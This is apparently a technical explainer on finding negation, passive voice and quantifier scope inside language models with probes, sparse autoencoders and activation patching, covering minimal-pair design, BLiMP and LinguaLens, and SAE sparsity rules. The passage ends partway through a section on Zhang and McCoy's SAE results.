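# Locating negation, passivisation and quantifier scope in language models with sparse autoencoders and activation patching

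## What would it mean to find a grammatical operation inside a language model?

*Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of the computations inside a neural network, with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Grammar suits this kind of study because linguists can usually say in advance how a grammatical change should affect a sentence. Negation turns a statement into its denial. Passivisation turns "The lawyer saved the author" into "The author was saved by the lawyer". Quantifier scope determines whether "Every farmer owns a donkey" is about many donkeys or one.

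Language models do not handle all of this reliably. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that recent models repeat their original answer in 37–71% of cases when "not" is added to the question, for instance answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Such scores describe behaviour, but leave open whether anything inside the model deserves the name "negation" and what evidence would show that it does.

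### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The models are trained to predict the next token. Given "The lawyer saved the", a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares that output with the token that actually came next, say "author", and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. The training text doesn't label the lawyer as the subject or the sentence as active. The model acquires whatever grammar it has because grammar helps it predict the next token.

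A language model gives each token of "The lawyer saved the author" its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a stored representation of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it through attention heads and an MLP layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At "saved", for example, a head can put most of its weight on "lawyer" and copy information about who did the saving. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, 9,216 in total, and training can make different heads specialise in different dependencies between words. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks of artificial neurons) work on one position at a time, so they can transform what a head has copied to "saved" but cannot bring in information from elsewhere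 in the sentence.

Since every component only adds, the final vector at a position is a sum. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write it in essentially this form:

h = E + Σᵢ (Aᵢ + Mᵢ)

E is the token's starting vector, and Aᵢ and Mᵢ are the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP in layer i. Each layer's contributions depend on what earlier layers have added, but because they are all summed, it is still sensible to ask how much a given layer pushed the model towards a given answer.

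The last step turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. If the logits of tokens a and b differ by Δ = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b), then a is e^Δ times as probable as b. Suppose the prompt is "The lawyer saved the author, so the author is now" and the candidates are "safe" and "dead". A logit difference of 2 in favour of "safe" makes it about 7.4 times as probable as "dead". Changing "saved" to "did not save" should lower the difference, ideally below zero.

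Measuring the shift in logit difference is more sensitive than counting right answers, because it also detects shifts too small to change the answer. When Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models, negating a prompt moved the logit difference in the correct direction at least 95% of the time, but the models preferred the correct answer on only 45–58% of the negated prompts. One of the failures was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

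In left-to-right language models, attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at a word cannot contain anything about the words after it. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the vector at "author" cannot mark the author as the person who was saved, since the sentence could still have continued "The author was happy". Only the vectors near the end can hold information about the whole sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore used the vector at the final full stop to represent the sentence in the three left-to-right models they studied.

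### What the three operations change

Negation changes the polarity of a clause, which is whether it is affirmative or negated. "The lawyer did not save the author" is true exactly when "The lawyer saved the author" is false. With many pairs of opposite words, both can be false. A lawyer can be neither friendly nor unfriendly, so a model that treats "not friendly" as "unfriendly" is computing something slightly different from negation. English marks negation with a separate word, and with most verbs it also adds "did" and removes the past tense from the verb, so even this operation changes more than one word. Other languages build negation into the form of the verb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Japanese as an example.

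Passivisation rearranges a sentence without changing whether it is true. Linguists describe who did what to whom with thematic roles: the agent acts, and the patient is acted on. The lawyer is the agent and the author the patient in both "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer", but their grammatical positions differ. The passive can also drop the agent ("The author was saved"). Denning and colleagues compare the passive with "The author saved the lawyer", which keeps the active form and the words of the original but reverses the roles. A system that mostly tracks form should place this sentence closer to the original than the passive is, and a system that mostly tracks roles should do the reverse. The passive is a type of clause rather than a form of the verb. *The passive in English*, an essay on the linguistics blog Language Log, points out that English has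 no passive verb forms. For example, "saved" is the same word in "was saved" and "has saved".

Scope is the odd one out, because the words do not change. Quantifiers are expressions such as "every", "some" and "a", and when a sentence contains two of them, the interpretation of one may depend on the other. "Every farmer owns a donkey" has these two readings:

- Surface scope: ∀x (farmer(x) → ∃y (donkey(y) ∧ owns(x, y))). For every farmer there is at least one donkey, possibly a different one each time, which that farmer owns.
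- Inverse scope: ∃y (donkey(y) ∧ ∀x (farmer(x) → owns(x, y))). There is at least one donkey which every farmer owns, so the farmers share it.

A reading is called surface when the quantifiers take scope in the order a speaker says them, and inverse when the later quantifier has the wider scope. É. Kiss and Pafel (2017), in *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, illustrate both with "Some man danced with every woman".

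The farmer sentence is awkward to test because any situation that makes the inverse reading true also makes the surface reading true. If all the farmers share one donkey, then each farmer owns a donkey. Only a situation with different donkeys separates the two readings. In the dancing sentence, the surface reading entails the inverse reading, since if one man danced with every woman, then every woman danced with some man.

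Scope also interacts with negation. "Many celebrities didn't respect John" can mean that many celebrities lacked respect for him, or that it is false that many respected him. É. Kiss and Pafel observe that "John didn't respect many celebrities" lacks the corresponding inverse reading, so a sentence with both negation and a quantifier is not always ambiguous. "Operation" is a somewhat loose term for scope, since nobody performs it on the string of words. A model would have to settle on a reading, or keep both open, with no visible marker of which is meant.

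### Four claims that need different evidence

Someone who announces that a model "represents negation" could mean any of the following.

- The information is decodable. A separate classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a clause is negated.
- A feature responds to it. Some identifiable direction in the activations is strongly active on negated clauses and quiet on affirmative ones.
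- The model uses it. If a researcher changes that part of the activity, the output changes in the way the grammar predicts.
- There is a known circuit. Researchers can name the components that register the negation, pass it on and turn it into a different prediction.

Researchers usually show decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with known labels and tested on new examples. A well-known weakness of probes is that they learn from whatever correlates with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word is present and inferring the category from that. Millière describes one safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence about grammar.

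Features here usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Its advantage over a probe is that it is trained without labels, so if an entry tracks negation, the experimenter did not put it there. But this is still a correlation. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers have to intervene by removing its activity or replacing it with activity from another sentence. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring or inserting it alone produces the behaviour.

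Finding a circuit is more demanding still. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the network as a graph of nodes and weighted connections and define a circuit as the minimal subgraph responsible for a task. For "The lawyer did not save the author, so the author is now", finding the circuit would require identifying which heads carry information from "not" to later positions, where the model combines that information with "save", and what then lowers the logit of "safe". Because the subgraph must be minimal, it can't include anything the task doesn't need.

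The four do not strictly build on one another. A model could use polarity information spread across hundreds of features, none of which tracks polarity by itself, and it could use information in a form that a simple probe misses.

An experiment on tense shows that information can be decodable from a model without being used by it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from these models with 78–83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and they did about as well on models whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since probe accuracy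 for tense dropped to 60–63% when the starting vectors were random. These were small models with pre-transformer architectures, but the reasoning does not depend on the architecture, because information can be present in any model's activations as a result of coming along with something else.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found the same gap between decodability and use by intervening. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on nested brackets, where predicting the next closing bracket requires finding the opening bracket it must match. The nesting depth was decodable from the residual stream, but on the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that encoded it did not reduce accuracy. Masking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy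 on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Further interventions showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes, so calling them "unused" is too strong. The deletion test shows only that the models could do without the depth directions at the place where the researchers removed them.

Finding sparse features that align with a probe does not by itself show that the model uses them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of sparse features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model: the 100 most aligned with a probe for truthfulness, and the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Twelve features were in both sets. Removing 16 shared features flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the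 probe and 1% for random ones. On held-out statements, with sets of 28 features, the shared features still had a larger effect than the probe-only ones, but the difference was smaller (12% against 8.5%).

### Detecting "not" and representing a negated clause

Even a feature that the model demonstrably uses may have the wrong label. The simplest possibility is that a "negation feature" just detects the word "not". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) calls this type a single-token feature, meaning one whose activation is dominated by a single vocabulary item and its variants.

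There is some reason to expect sparse autoencoders to favour such cues. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined candidate "reasoning features", which were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of these candidates became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text with no reasoning in it. They argue that training for sparsity favours keeping one stable cue over keeping the many varied forms that the same behaviour can take. They derive this in a deliberately simplified mathematical model, so it is more a motivation than a proof. If it also applies to grammar, negation features seem likely to track the word "not", because it is a very stable cue.

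The word "not" is an unreliable guide to whether a sentence's main clause is negated. "The lawyer who did not smile saved the author" contains "not", but the lawyer did save the author. "The lawyer never saved the author" and "Nobody saved the author" are negated without it. A detector for the word "not" is active in the first sentence and inactive in the other two. A representation of clause polarity would have to attach the negation to the smiling in the first sentence and to the saving in the others, and it would have to be available after the verb, which identifies what is being denied. The word detector may well be the first part of the real circuit, because a model has to register "not" before it can use it. But amplifying the detector might only make the model write "not" more often.

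The cues for the passive are "was", a participle and "by". "The lawyer was waiting by the author" has "was" and "by" but is active. "The author, saved by the lawyer, went home" contains a passive without "was", and "The author was saved" has no "by". Pullum (2014), in *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive*, collects published criticism of the passive by writers who could not tell passives from actives. Beyond the cues, two representations are worth finding, one of the passive construction and one of the lawyer as agent. The first should change when "The lawyer saved the author" becomes passive, while the second should stay the same but change when the nouns swap places in the active sentence.

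A detector for "every" or "a" cannot identify quantifier scope, because it gives the same value on both readings of a sentence such as "Every farmer owns a donkey". The surrounding text can indicate which reading is meant, but a feature may then be responding to a cue in that text rather than to scope. If one passage continues "Its name is Bella" and another "The donkeys are all brown", a feature that separates them may only be responding to singular and plural. The continuation also cannot change the activations on the sentence itself, because attention only reaches backwards. Those activations can differ only when earlier text favours one of the readings, and a candidate feature would then have to keep separating the readings when that earlier text is reworded.

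## How are sentence pairs built that differ in only one operation?

When researchers compare a model's activity on two sentences, any difference between the sentences could explain what they find. A perfect minimal pair, which differs only in the grammatical operation, is impossible for negation, passivisation and quantifier scope. The table gives one pair for each operation and lists what else changes. The scope pair needs an extra sentence of context because the ambiguous sentence stays the same.

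| | Negation | Passivisation | Quantifier scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | "The cat slept" / "The cat did not sleep" | "The lawyer saved the author" / "The author was saved by the lawyer" | "The farmers buy separately" or "The farmers buy jointly", followed by "Every farmer owns a donkey" |
| Length | 3 words, then 5 | 5 words, then 7 | same |
| Position of the verb | third, then fifth | third, then fourth | same |
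| Word order | same | nouns change places | same |
| Added words | "did", "not" | "was", "by" | none, but one context word differs |
| Verb form | "slept", then "sleep" | "saved" as past tense, then as participle | same |
| Word frequency | two very common words added, "sleep" for "slept" | two very common words added | "jointly" and "separately" may differ |
| Truth value | reversed | same | can differ between the readings |

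Better wording removes some of these differences. "The cat will sleep" and "The cat will not sleep" have the same verb form and differ by one word instead of two. Rewording cannot remove the difference in truth value, because negation reverses whether a sentence is true.

Making a sentence with two quantifiers passive can also change their scope, and so change whether the sentence is true. The surface reading of "Every farmer owns a donkey" allows a different donkey for each farmer, while the surface reading of "A donkey is owned by every farmer" requires all the farmers to share one. Using definite nouns such as "the lawyer" avoids this problem.

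### Which token corresponds to which?

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, so a researcher has to decide which positions in the two sentences correspond. In "The cat slept" and "The cat did not sleep", matching words by their order pairs "slept" with "did", because both come third. The researcher could instead match words by function, which pairs "slept" with "sleep", but "did" now carries the past tense and "not" has no partner. Swapping the activations at "The" and "cat" changes nothing, because a left-to-right model produces identical vectors for them in both sentences.

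Active and passive sentences are harder to match token by token. "Lawyer" is the second word of the active sentence and the last word of the passive one. Only "The" comes before it in the active, while the rest of the sentence comes before it in the passive, so a difference between the two "lawyer" vectors may only reflect how much text came before. Matching the two subjects instead pairs "lawyer" with "author", which refer to different people. Under either scheme, "was" and "by" have no counterpart, because the passive has seven tokens and the active has five.

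Two sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which patches activations between clean and corrupted prompts, leaves out every corruption that adds or drops words. It also excludes examples in which replacing or misspelling a word changes the token count. This makes the token positions line up, but the results may not hold for the excluded sentences.

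Adding up a component's effects across all positions in a sentence can hide them, because the component may make the answer more likely at one position and less likely at another, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They ranked the connections inside GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, by importance. Letting opposite effects cancel across positions changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with about 4% when one method was repeated on different samples.

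Their own solution is to label each span of text by its role. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as a single position called "Subject", even though they differ in length. This works well for pooling sentences of different lengths, as long as the spans always come in the same order. A schema with the order agent, verb, patient fits every active sentence but no passive, because the patient comes first in a passive.

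### Remedies for unequal length, and their costs

The strictest remedy is to generate every sentence from one template of fixed length, so that each position plays the same role in every example. Haklay and colleagues' simplest dataset does this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where only the words in fixed slots vary. However, the result may hold only for that template.

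A filler word can also match sentence length within a single pair, as in "The cat is now asleep" and "The cat is not asleep". But this compares "not" with "now", so a feature for "now" will look like a negation feature with the sign reversed. Using several fillers, such as "still", "really" and "often", and keeping only what distinguishes "not" from all of them reduces this problem.

Filler words work less well for the passive. "The lawyer had saved the author today" is as long as "The author was saved by the lawyer" and has "saved" in the same position, but it also differs in tense, adds the word "today" and ends differently.

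Another option is to leave the lengths unequal and compare at one position that both inputs share. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models how far they agreed with political statements and with rewrites of them, including negated and passive versions. They patched only the final position of the prompt, just before the model answers with a digit from 1 to 7, because the versions differ in length. This avoids having to align the inputs, but it can only show information that has already reached the end of the prompt, not where the model processed "not". After the last layer, the vector at the final position also determines the answer, so copying it from the original run necessarily restores the original response.

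Comparing sentence pairs at the verb suits negation, because "not" comes before the verb in "The cat will not sleep", but it is less suited to the passive. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the model has not yet processed "by the lawyer", which identifies who did the saving, when it reaches "saved".

If no alignment works, researchers can corrupt a prompt with random noise instead of using a second sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) allows this but favours replacing tokens, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", because the model then stays in states that ordinary text produces. Noise is also less suited to studying grammar because it destroys information indiscriminately, whereas negating a sentence specifically changes its polarity.

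### The LinguaLens rules

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, wrote down explicit rules for such pairs. Their dataset covers 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, with 50 pairs for each, and they use it to rank the features of sparse autoencoders. One sentence in each pair contains the phenomenon. The other, the counterfactual, comes from editing the phenomenon out, under two conditions:

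- Minimal edit: change only the smallest unit that carries the phenomenon.
- Semantic preservation: keep the content and the roles of the participants, so that both sentences are true in the same situations.

Negation cannot meet the second condition, because removing a negation changes the sentence's truth value. The paper's instructions for building the dataset include a looser version, which requires the smallest possible difference in meaning. Negation can meet this version, since both sentences can describe the same cat, event and time and differ only in polarity. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting their rewrites into those that reverse meaning, including negation, and those that preserve it, including the passive.

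For the passive, editing only the smallest unit conflicts with preserving the meaning. The paper's example of a minimal edit replaces "is eaten" with "eats". This turns "The fish is eaten" into "The fish eats", which makes the fish the eater instead of the food. It turns "The fish is eaten by the cat" into "The fish eats by the cat", which also changes the roles and is barely English. Preserving the meaning requires "The cat eats the fish", which swaps the nouns and drops "by", so it is no longer an edit to the smallest unit. I wouldn't trust a feature found with the shorter edit as a passive feature, because it may be tracking whether the fish is the one eating.

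Some of the paper's published sample pairs also break its requirement that the counterfactual be grammatical. "He was able to stabilize the situation" becomes "He was able to stable the situation", and "Have you seen the blue notebook anywhere?" becomes "Have you seen blue notebook anywhere?" If many pairs in a set are like this, a feature that responds to grammatical English will score highly, whichever phenomenon the set is meant to test. Jing and colleagues wrote five pairs per phenomenon by hand, had language models expand them to 50, then edited and cross-checked the results, so errors can enter at several stages.

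Huang and colleagues also used a model to write the passive sentences, then checked them by hand. Only 194 of the 239 statements had a valid passive version, while all 239 had a negated one. A fair comparison of the two operations would have to use only the 194 statements with both versions.

### Pairs for an ambiguous sentence

A scope pair can vary either what follows "Every farmer owns a donkey" or what comes before it.

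To test which reading of a scope-ambiguous sentence is more likely under a model, a researcher can compare the probabilities of two continuations, such as "Its name is Bella" and "The donkeys are all brown". But the activations on the ambiguous sentence are the same whichever continuation follows, so patching them from one case into the other changes nothing.

Varying the earlier context gives two sets. If "Every farmer owns a donkey" follows either "The farmers buy separately" or "The farmers buy jointly", its tokens are the same in both sets, and they are in the same positions if the two adverbs have the same number of tokens. But the vector at "donkey" may differ only because it carries information about the adverb. As a control, the same two contexts can be put before "Every farmer owns the donkey", which is about one particular donkey and so lacks the ambiguity. A difference that is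 just as large there has little to do with scope. A difference that appears only with "a donkey" is more likely to reflect scope, though it still has to appear with other wordings of the context.

### What BLiMP covers

The best-known collection of English minimal pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated from templates written by linguists. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model succeeds if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The two sentences differ in at most one vocabulary item and have equal length, but length is measured in dictionary entries, and "drop by" is a single entry, so anyone who wants to patch between them still has to count tokens.

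BLiMP touches all three operations without testing any of them directly:

- Passive: three sets contain passives, but in each pair both sentences are passive. "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina's supervisor" contrasts with "Jeffrey's sons are smiled by Tina's supervisor". This tests which verbs allow a passive.
- Negation: one set contrasts "had not ever" with "had really ever". "Really" is a length-matched filler, but "ever" needs something like a negation to be acceptable, so the affirmative sentence is always the ungrammatical one.
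- Quantifiers: the pairs test which quantifiers can appear where. "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is acceptable and "No boy knew at most six guys" is not. Scope does not fit the format, because it involves two readings of one acceptable sentence.

One BLiMP set could become a good negation test if "ever" were deleted from its sentences. The set contrasts "Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches" with "Those turtles that are not boring April could ever break those couches". Without "ever", both sentences are grammatical and have the same words and length, but "not" negates the main clause in the first and the relative clause in the second.

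In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) use the original BLiMP pairs to look for sparse features that respond to ungrammatical sentences in six models. They assume that the two sentences in a pair convey the same message and differ only in grammaticality. This is doubtful for some pairs, since insulting somebody and smiling are different messages. Removing the candidate features often made ungrammatical sentences more probable, as they had predicted, but usually affected the grammatical ones too. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, passed all their tests. The original pairs are suited to studying grammaticality, but to study an operation, researchers need pairs in which both sentences are grammatical and only the operation varies.

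*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for their implausible meanings and lack of structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues point out that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, as with "Sam ran around some glaciers", so the comparison is still fair. This reasonably addresses the criticism about plausibility, but not the one about variety. Variety matters more in a search for features, because a feature can separate the pairs by responding to something peculiar to the template.

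### Separating the word from the operation

Jing and colleagues checked some of their features on similar constructions. Their past-tense feature was active on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences for each of four other suffixes, including "-ing" and "-ness". This rules out a feature for suffixes in general, but not one for the letters "-ed", because none of the other suffixes contains them. A more informative control would use sentences that have the cue without the operation, such as "-ed" without the past tense.

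A crossed design includes every combination of the two. For negation, the operation is whether the main clause is negated and the cue is whether "not" appears anywhere:

- Negated, with "not": "The lawyer who was often late was not kind."
- Negated, without "not": "The lawyer who was often late was never kind."
- Affirmative, with "not": "The lawyer who was not late was often kind."
- Affirmative, without "not": "The lawyer who was often late was often kind."

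All four have nine words and end in "kind", so a researcher can compare a feature's activation at that word. Call the four activations a₁₁, a₁₀, a₀₁ and a₀₀, in the order of the list. Two averages then separate the explanations:

operation effect = ½(a₁₁ + a₁₀) − ½(a₀₁ + a₀₀)

word effect = ½(a₁₁ + a₀₁) − ½(a₁₀ + a₀₀)

The table gives the values for three idealised features, each either on (1) or off (0) at "kind".

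| Feature is on if | a₁₁ | a₁₀ | a₀₁ | a₀₀ | Operation effect | Word effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" occurred earlier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| any negative word occurred earlier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| the main clause is negated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary pair compares only a₁₁ with a₀₀, and that difference is 1 for all three features. A feature active only at the word "not" would be inactive at "kind" in all four sentences.

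In these sentences the main clause comes last, so a feature that tracks negation in the main clause gives the same values as one that responds to any recent negative word. Sentences that end with the relative clause separate the two features, such as "The lawyer was not kind to people who were often late" and "The lawyer was often kind to people who were not late". At the full stop, the feature that responds to recent negative words is more active on the second sentence, even though its main clause is affirmative.

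The passive has several cues, and each needs its own crossing. These four sentences cross the passive with "by":

- Passive, with "by": "The author was saved by the lawyer."
- Passive, without "by": "The author was saved from the lawyer."
- Active, with "by": "The author was waiting by the lawyer."
- Active, without "by": "The author was waiting for the lawyer."

The four sentences have the same length and all contain "was", but the passives always have "saved" and the actives always have "waiting". Replacing "was waiting" with "had waited" removes the contrast between "-ed" and "-ing", but then only the passives contain "was". No single set of four can hold everything constant, because in English "was" followed by the past participle of a verb like "save" is normally the passive. A convincing passive feature would have to distinguish passives from actives in several such sets. It would also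 have to stay off in "The lawyer saved the author", an active sentence where the author has the same role as in the passive.

### Held-out verbs and templates

A sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, and the one that best separates a set of pairs may respond to something particular to that set. The standard protection is to choose the feature on some sentences and test it on others. How well this works depends on how the test sentences differ from those used to choose the feature.

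Holding out verbs means choosing the feature on some verbs, such as "saved", "praised" and "followed", and testing it on others, such as "blamed" and "invited". A feature for the phrase "was saved" fails this test, but a feature for "was" in third position passes because the new verbs appear in the same template. That feature fails when templates are held out too, as in "Yesterday the author was blamed" or "The author we met got invited". The hardest test uses new verbs in new templates.

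A random split of template-generated pairs does neither of these reliably. Hardy and Padó chose their features on 80% of BLiMP and tested on the other 20%. They split the pairs within each phenomenon, so the same templates can appear in both parts.

BLiMP's results show that a model's score can depend heavily on the template. Four of its sets test whether a model distinguishes sentences that require "that" from sentences that require a question word such as "who". GPT-2 got 97% and 94% right on the two sets where the correct sentence has "that", as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad". It got 56%, close to guessing, on the two where the correct sentence has a question word, as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like". Testing only the "that" sentences would have suggested that GPT-2 follows a rule that it did not apply to the others.

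Warstadt and colleagues also suggest testing with invented words. An English speaker can recognise "The author was blicked by the lawyer" as passive without knowing the verb, and a feature that responds to it cannot depend on memorised information about that verb. But tokenisers usually split invented words into several tokens, so the active and passive versions need the same invented form, and the comparison has to start after its last token.

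## How does a sparse autoencoder produce candidate features, and how are they ranked?

Researchers with a good set of pairs still have to find which part of the model's activity carries the difference they are looking for. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a linguist would recognise. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features than dimensions and so stores them as overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at a time. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, treat this as a useful hypothesis with some known counterexamples. If it is roughly right, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that has to describe each activation with a few directions, should find the ones the model uses.

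### From an activation to a few features

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the language model's activation vector, f lists one activation value per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors, so x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Training adjusts only the SAE's weights to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between x and x̂.

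Because an SAE has more features than x has dimensions, it could copy x perfectly without finding anything interesting. A sparsity rule prevents this. Early SAEs used a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. Two other rules are now common:

- TopK keeps the K largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction loss alone.
- JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the cost of each one.

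For a toy example, suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, the first for negation and the second for past tense. At "sleep" in "The cat did not sleep", let x = (3, 5). The dictionary has three features:

- Feature 1, negation: d₁ = (1, 0)
- Feature 2, past tense: d₂ = (0, 1)
- Feature 3, "did not": d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder and has no bias terms. The three features score 3, 5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. TopK with K = 1 keeps only feature 3. The reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), and the squared error is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. JumpReLU with a threshold of 5.5 for every feature gives the same result. For a weaker activation such as (1, 1), the scores are 1, 1 and 1.4, so TopK still keeps feature 3 but JumpReLU keeps nothing.

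The value of λ affects which features an SAE learns. Features 1 and 2, with activations 3 and 5, rebuild x exactly at a loss of 2λ. Feature 3 alone has a loss of 0.36 + λ, which is lower whenever λ is above 0.36. So a very sparse SAE could learn a feature for "did not" and none for negation, even though the toy model stores negation separately. Researchers have seen SAEs learn such compounds in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list whether this also happens in real language models as an open problem.

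TopK has a further drawback for minimal pairs, because whether a feature is active depends on the scores of the other features. Adding "not" to a sentence brings in new features, which can push another feature out of the top K even if that feature's score has not changed. Its disappearance would look like an effect of negation. He et al. avoid this problem by converting their TopK SAEs to JumpReLU after training, with a threshold that leaves K features active on average.

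### Training on the pairs or on ordinary text

Researchers can train an SAE on the minimal pairs themselves, or train it on ordinary text and use the pairs only to select features. Ordinary text provides far more data. A set of 3,000 pairs with eight tokens per sentence has 3,000 × 2 × 8 = 48,000 tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) describes Google's earlier set of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens depending on the size of the dictionary, which is over 80,000 times as many as the pairs contain. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a LessWrong post, describes a release trained on 750 million tokens, about 16,000 times as many as the pairs contain.

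McDougall and colleagues don't say how many activations they used to train Gemma Scope 2, but their settings imply at least about 205 million. They train on batches of 4,096 activations and take 50,000 steps just to raise the sparsity penalty to full strength. For Llama Scope, the evaluation alone used 50 million tokens (He and colleagues). The third large public set, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), also relies on broad pretraining text.

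| | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B parameters | Llama-3.1-8B | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| Activations | residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs | residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs | residual stream |
| Features per dictionary | about 16,000 to 1 million | about 32,000 or 128,000 | about 32,000 to 128,000 |
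| Active features per token | 10 to 150 | about 50 | 50 or 100 |
| Sparsity rule | JumpReLU | TopK, then JumpReLU | TopK |
| Training text | same kind as Gemma 3's pretraining text | SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, books and code | Qwen's own pretraining data |

A dictionary of 32,000 features is far too large for 48,000 activations, since the SAE could store nearly one feature per activation. A smaller dictionary avoids this, but the narrow range of sentences remains a problem. If every negated sentence in the set contains "did not", nothing in training favours separate features for "did", "not" and negation. Ordinary text also contains "The cat did sleep" and "The cat will not sleep", so separate features are more useful for reconstructing its activations. The main drawback of ordinary text is that a rare construction may not get its own feature.

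Users of a public set also have to choose among its dictionaries. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT* model card generally recommends dictionaries with 64,000 or 256,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active per token.

### What SAEs learn from controlled sentences

Training a sparse autoencoder on a controlled set of sentences can work when the dictionary is small and the concepts are few. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student" by combining 5 verbs with 77 occupations as both subject and object. For three language models, they represented each sentence by the final-layer vector at the full stop. They also tested three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector.

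Their ordinary SAEs used TopK with 1,024 to 4,096 features and were trained for 200 passes over the 23,717 training sentences. Their supervised SAEs had 159 features, one for each word in each position (77 + 77 + 5), and an extra loss term that pushed each feature to match its label. They scored a feature by the chance that it is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on one without it, so guessing would give 50%.

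In the language models, the ordinary SAEs scored 94–98% and the supervised ones over 99%. In the embedding models, the ordinary SAEs scored 73–93% and the supervised ones above 97%. Both types explained at least 96% of the variance in the activations. An SAE can therefore learn to distinguish "lawyer as subject" from "lawyer as object", which a detector for the word "lawyer" cannot do.

The ordinary SAEs still depended on knowing the concepts in advance. Zhang and McCoy gave each feature the label it fitted best on the training sentences, and for the language models they chose the SAE settings that gave the best feature scores on a validation set. The scores are averages over features, so a concept that no feature tracks does not lower them. Every sentence is active and affirmative, so the experiment does not test negation or the passive.

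The same paper offers a reason why a single feature for a grammatical role may be hard to find. It models a sentence vector as a sum of words bound to positions:

h ≈ W (Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b
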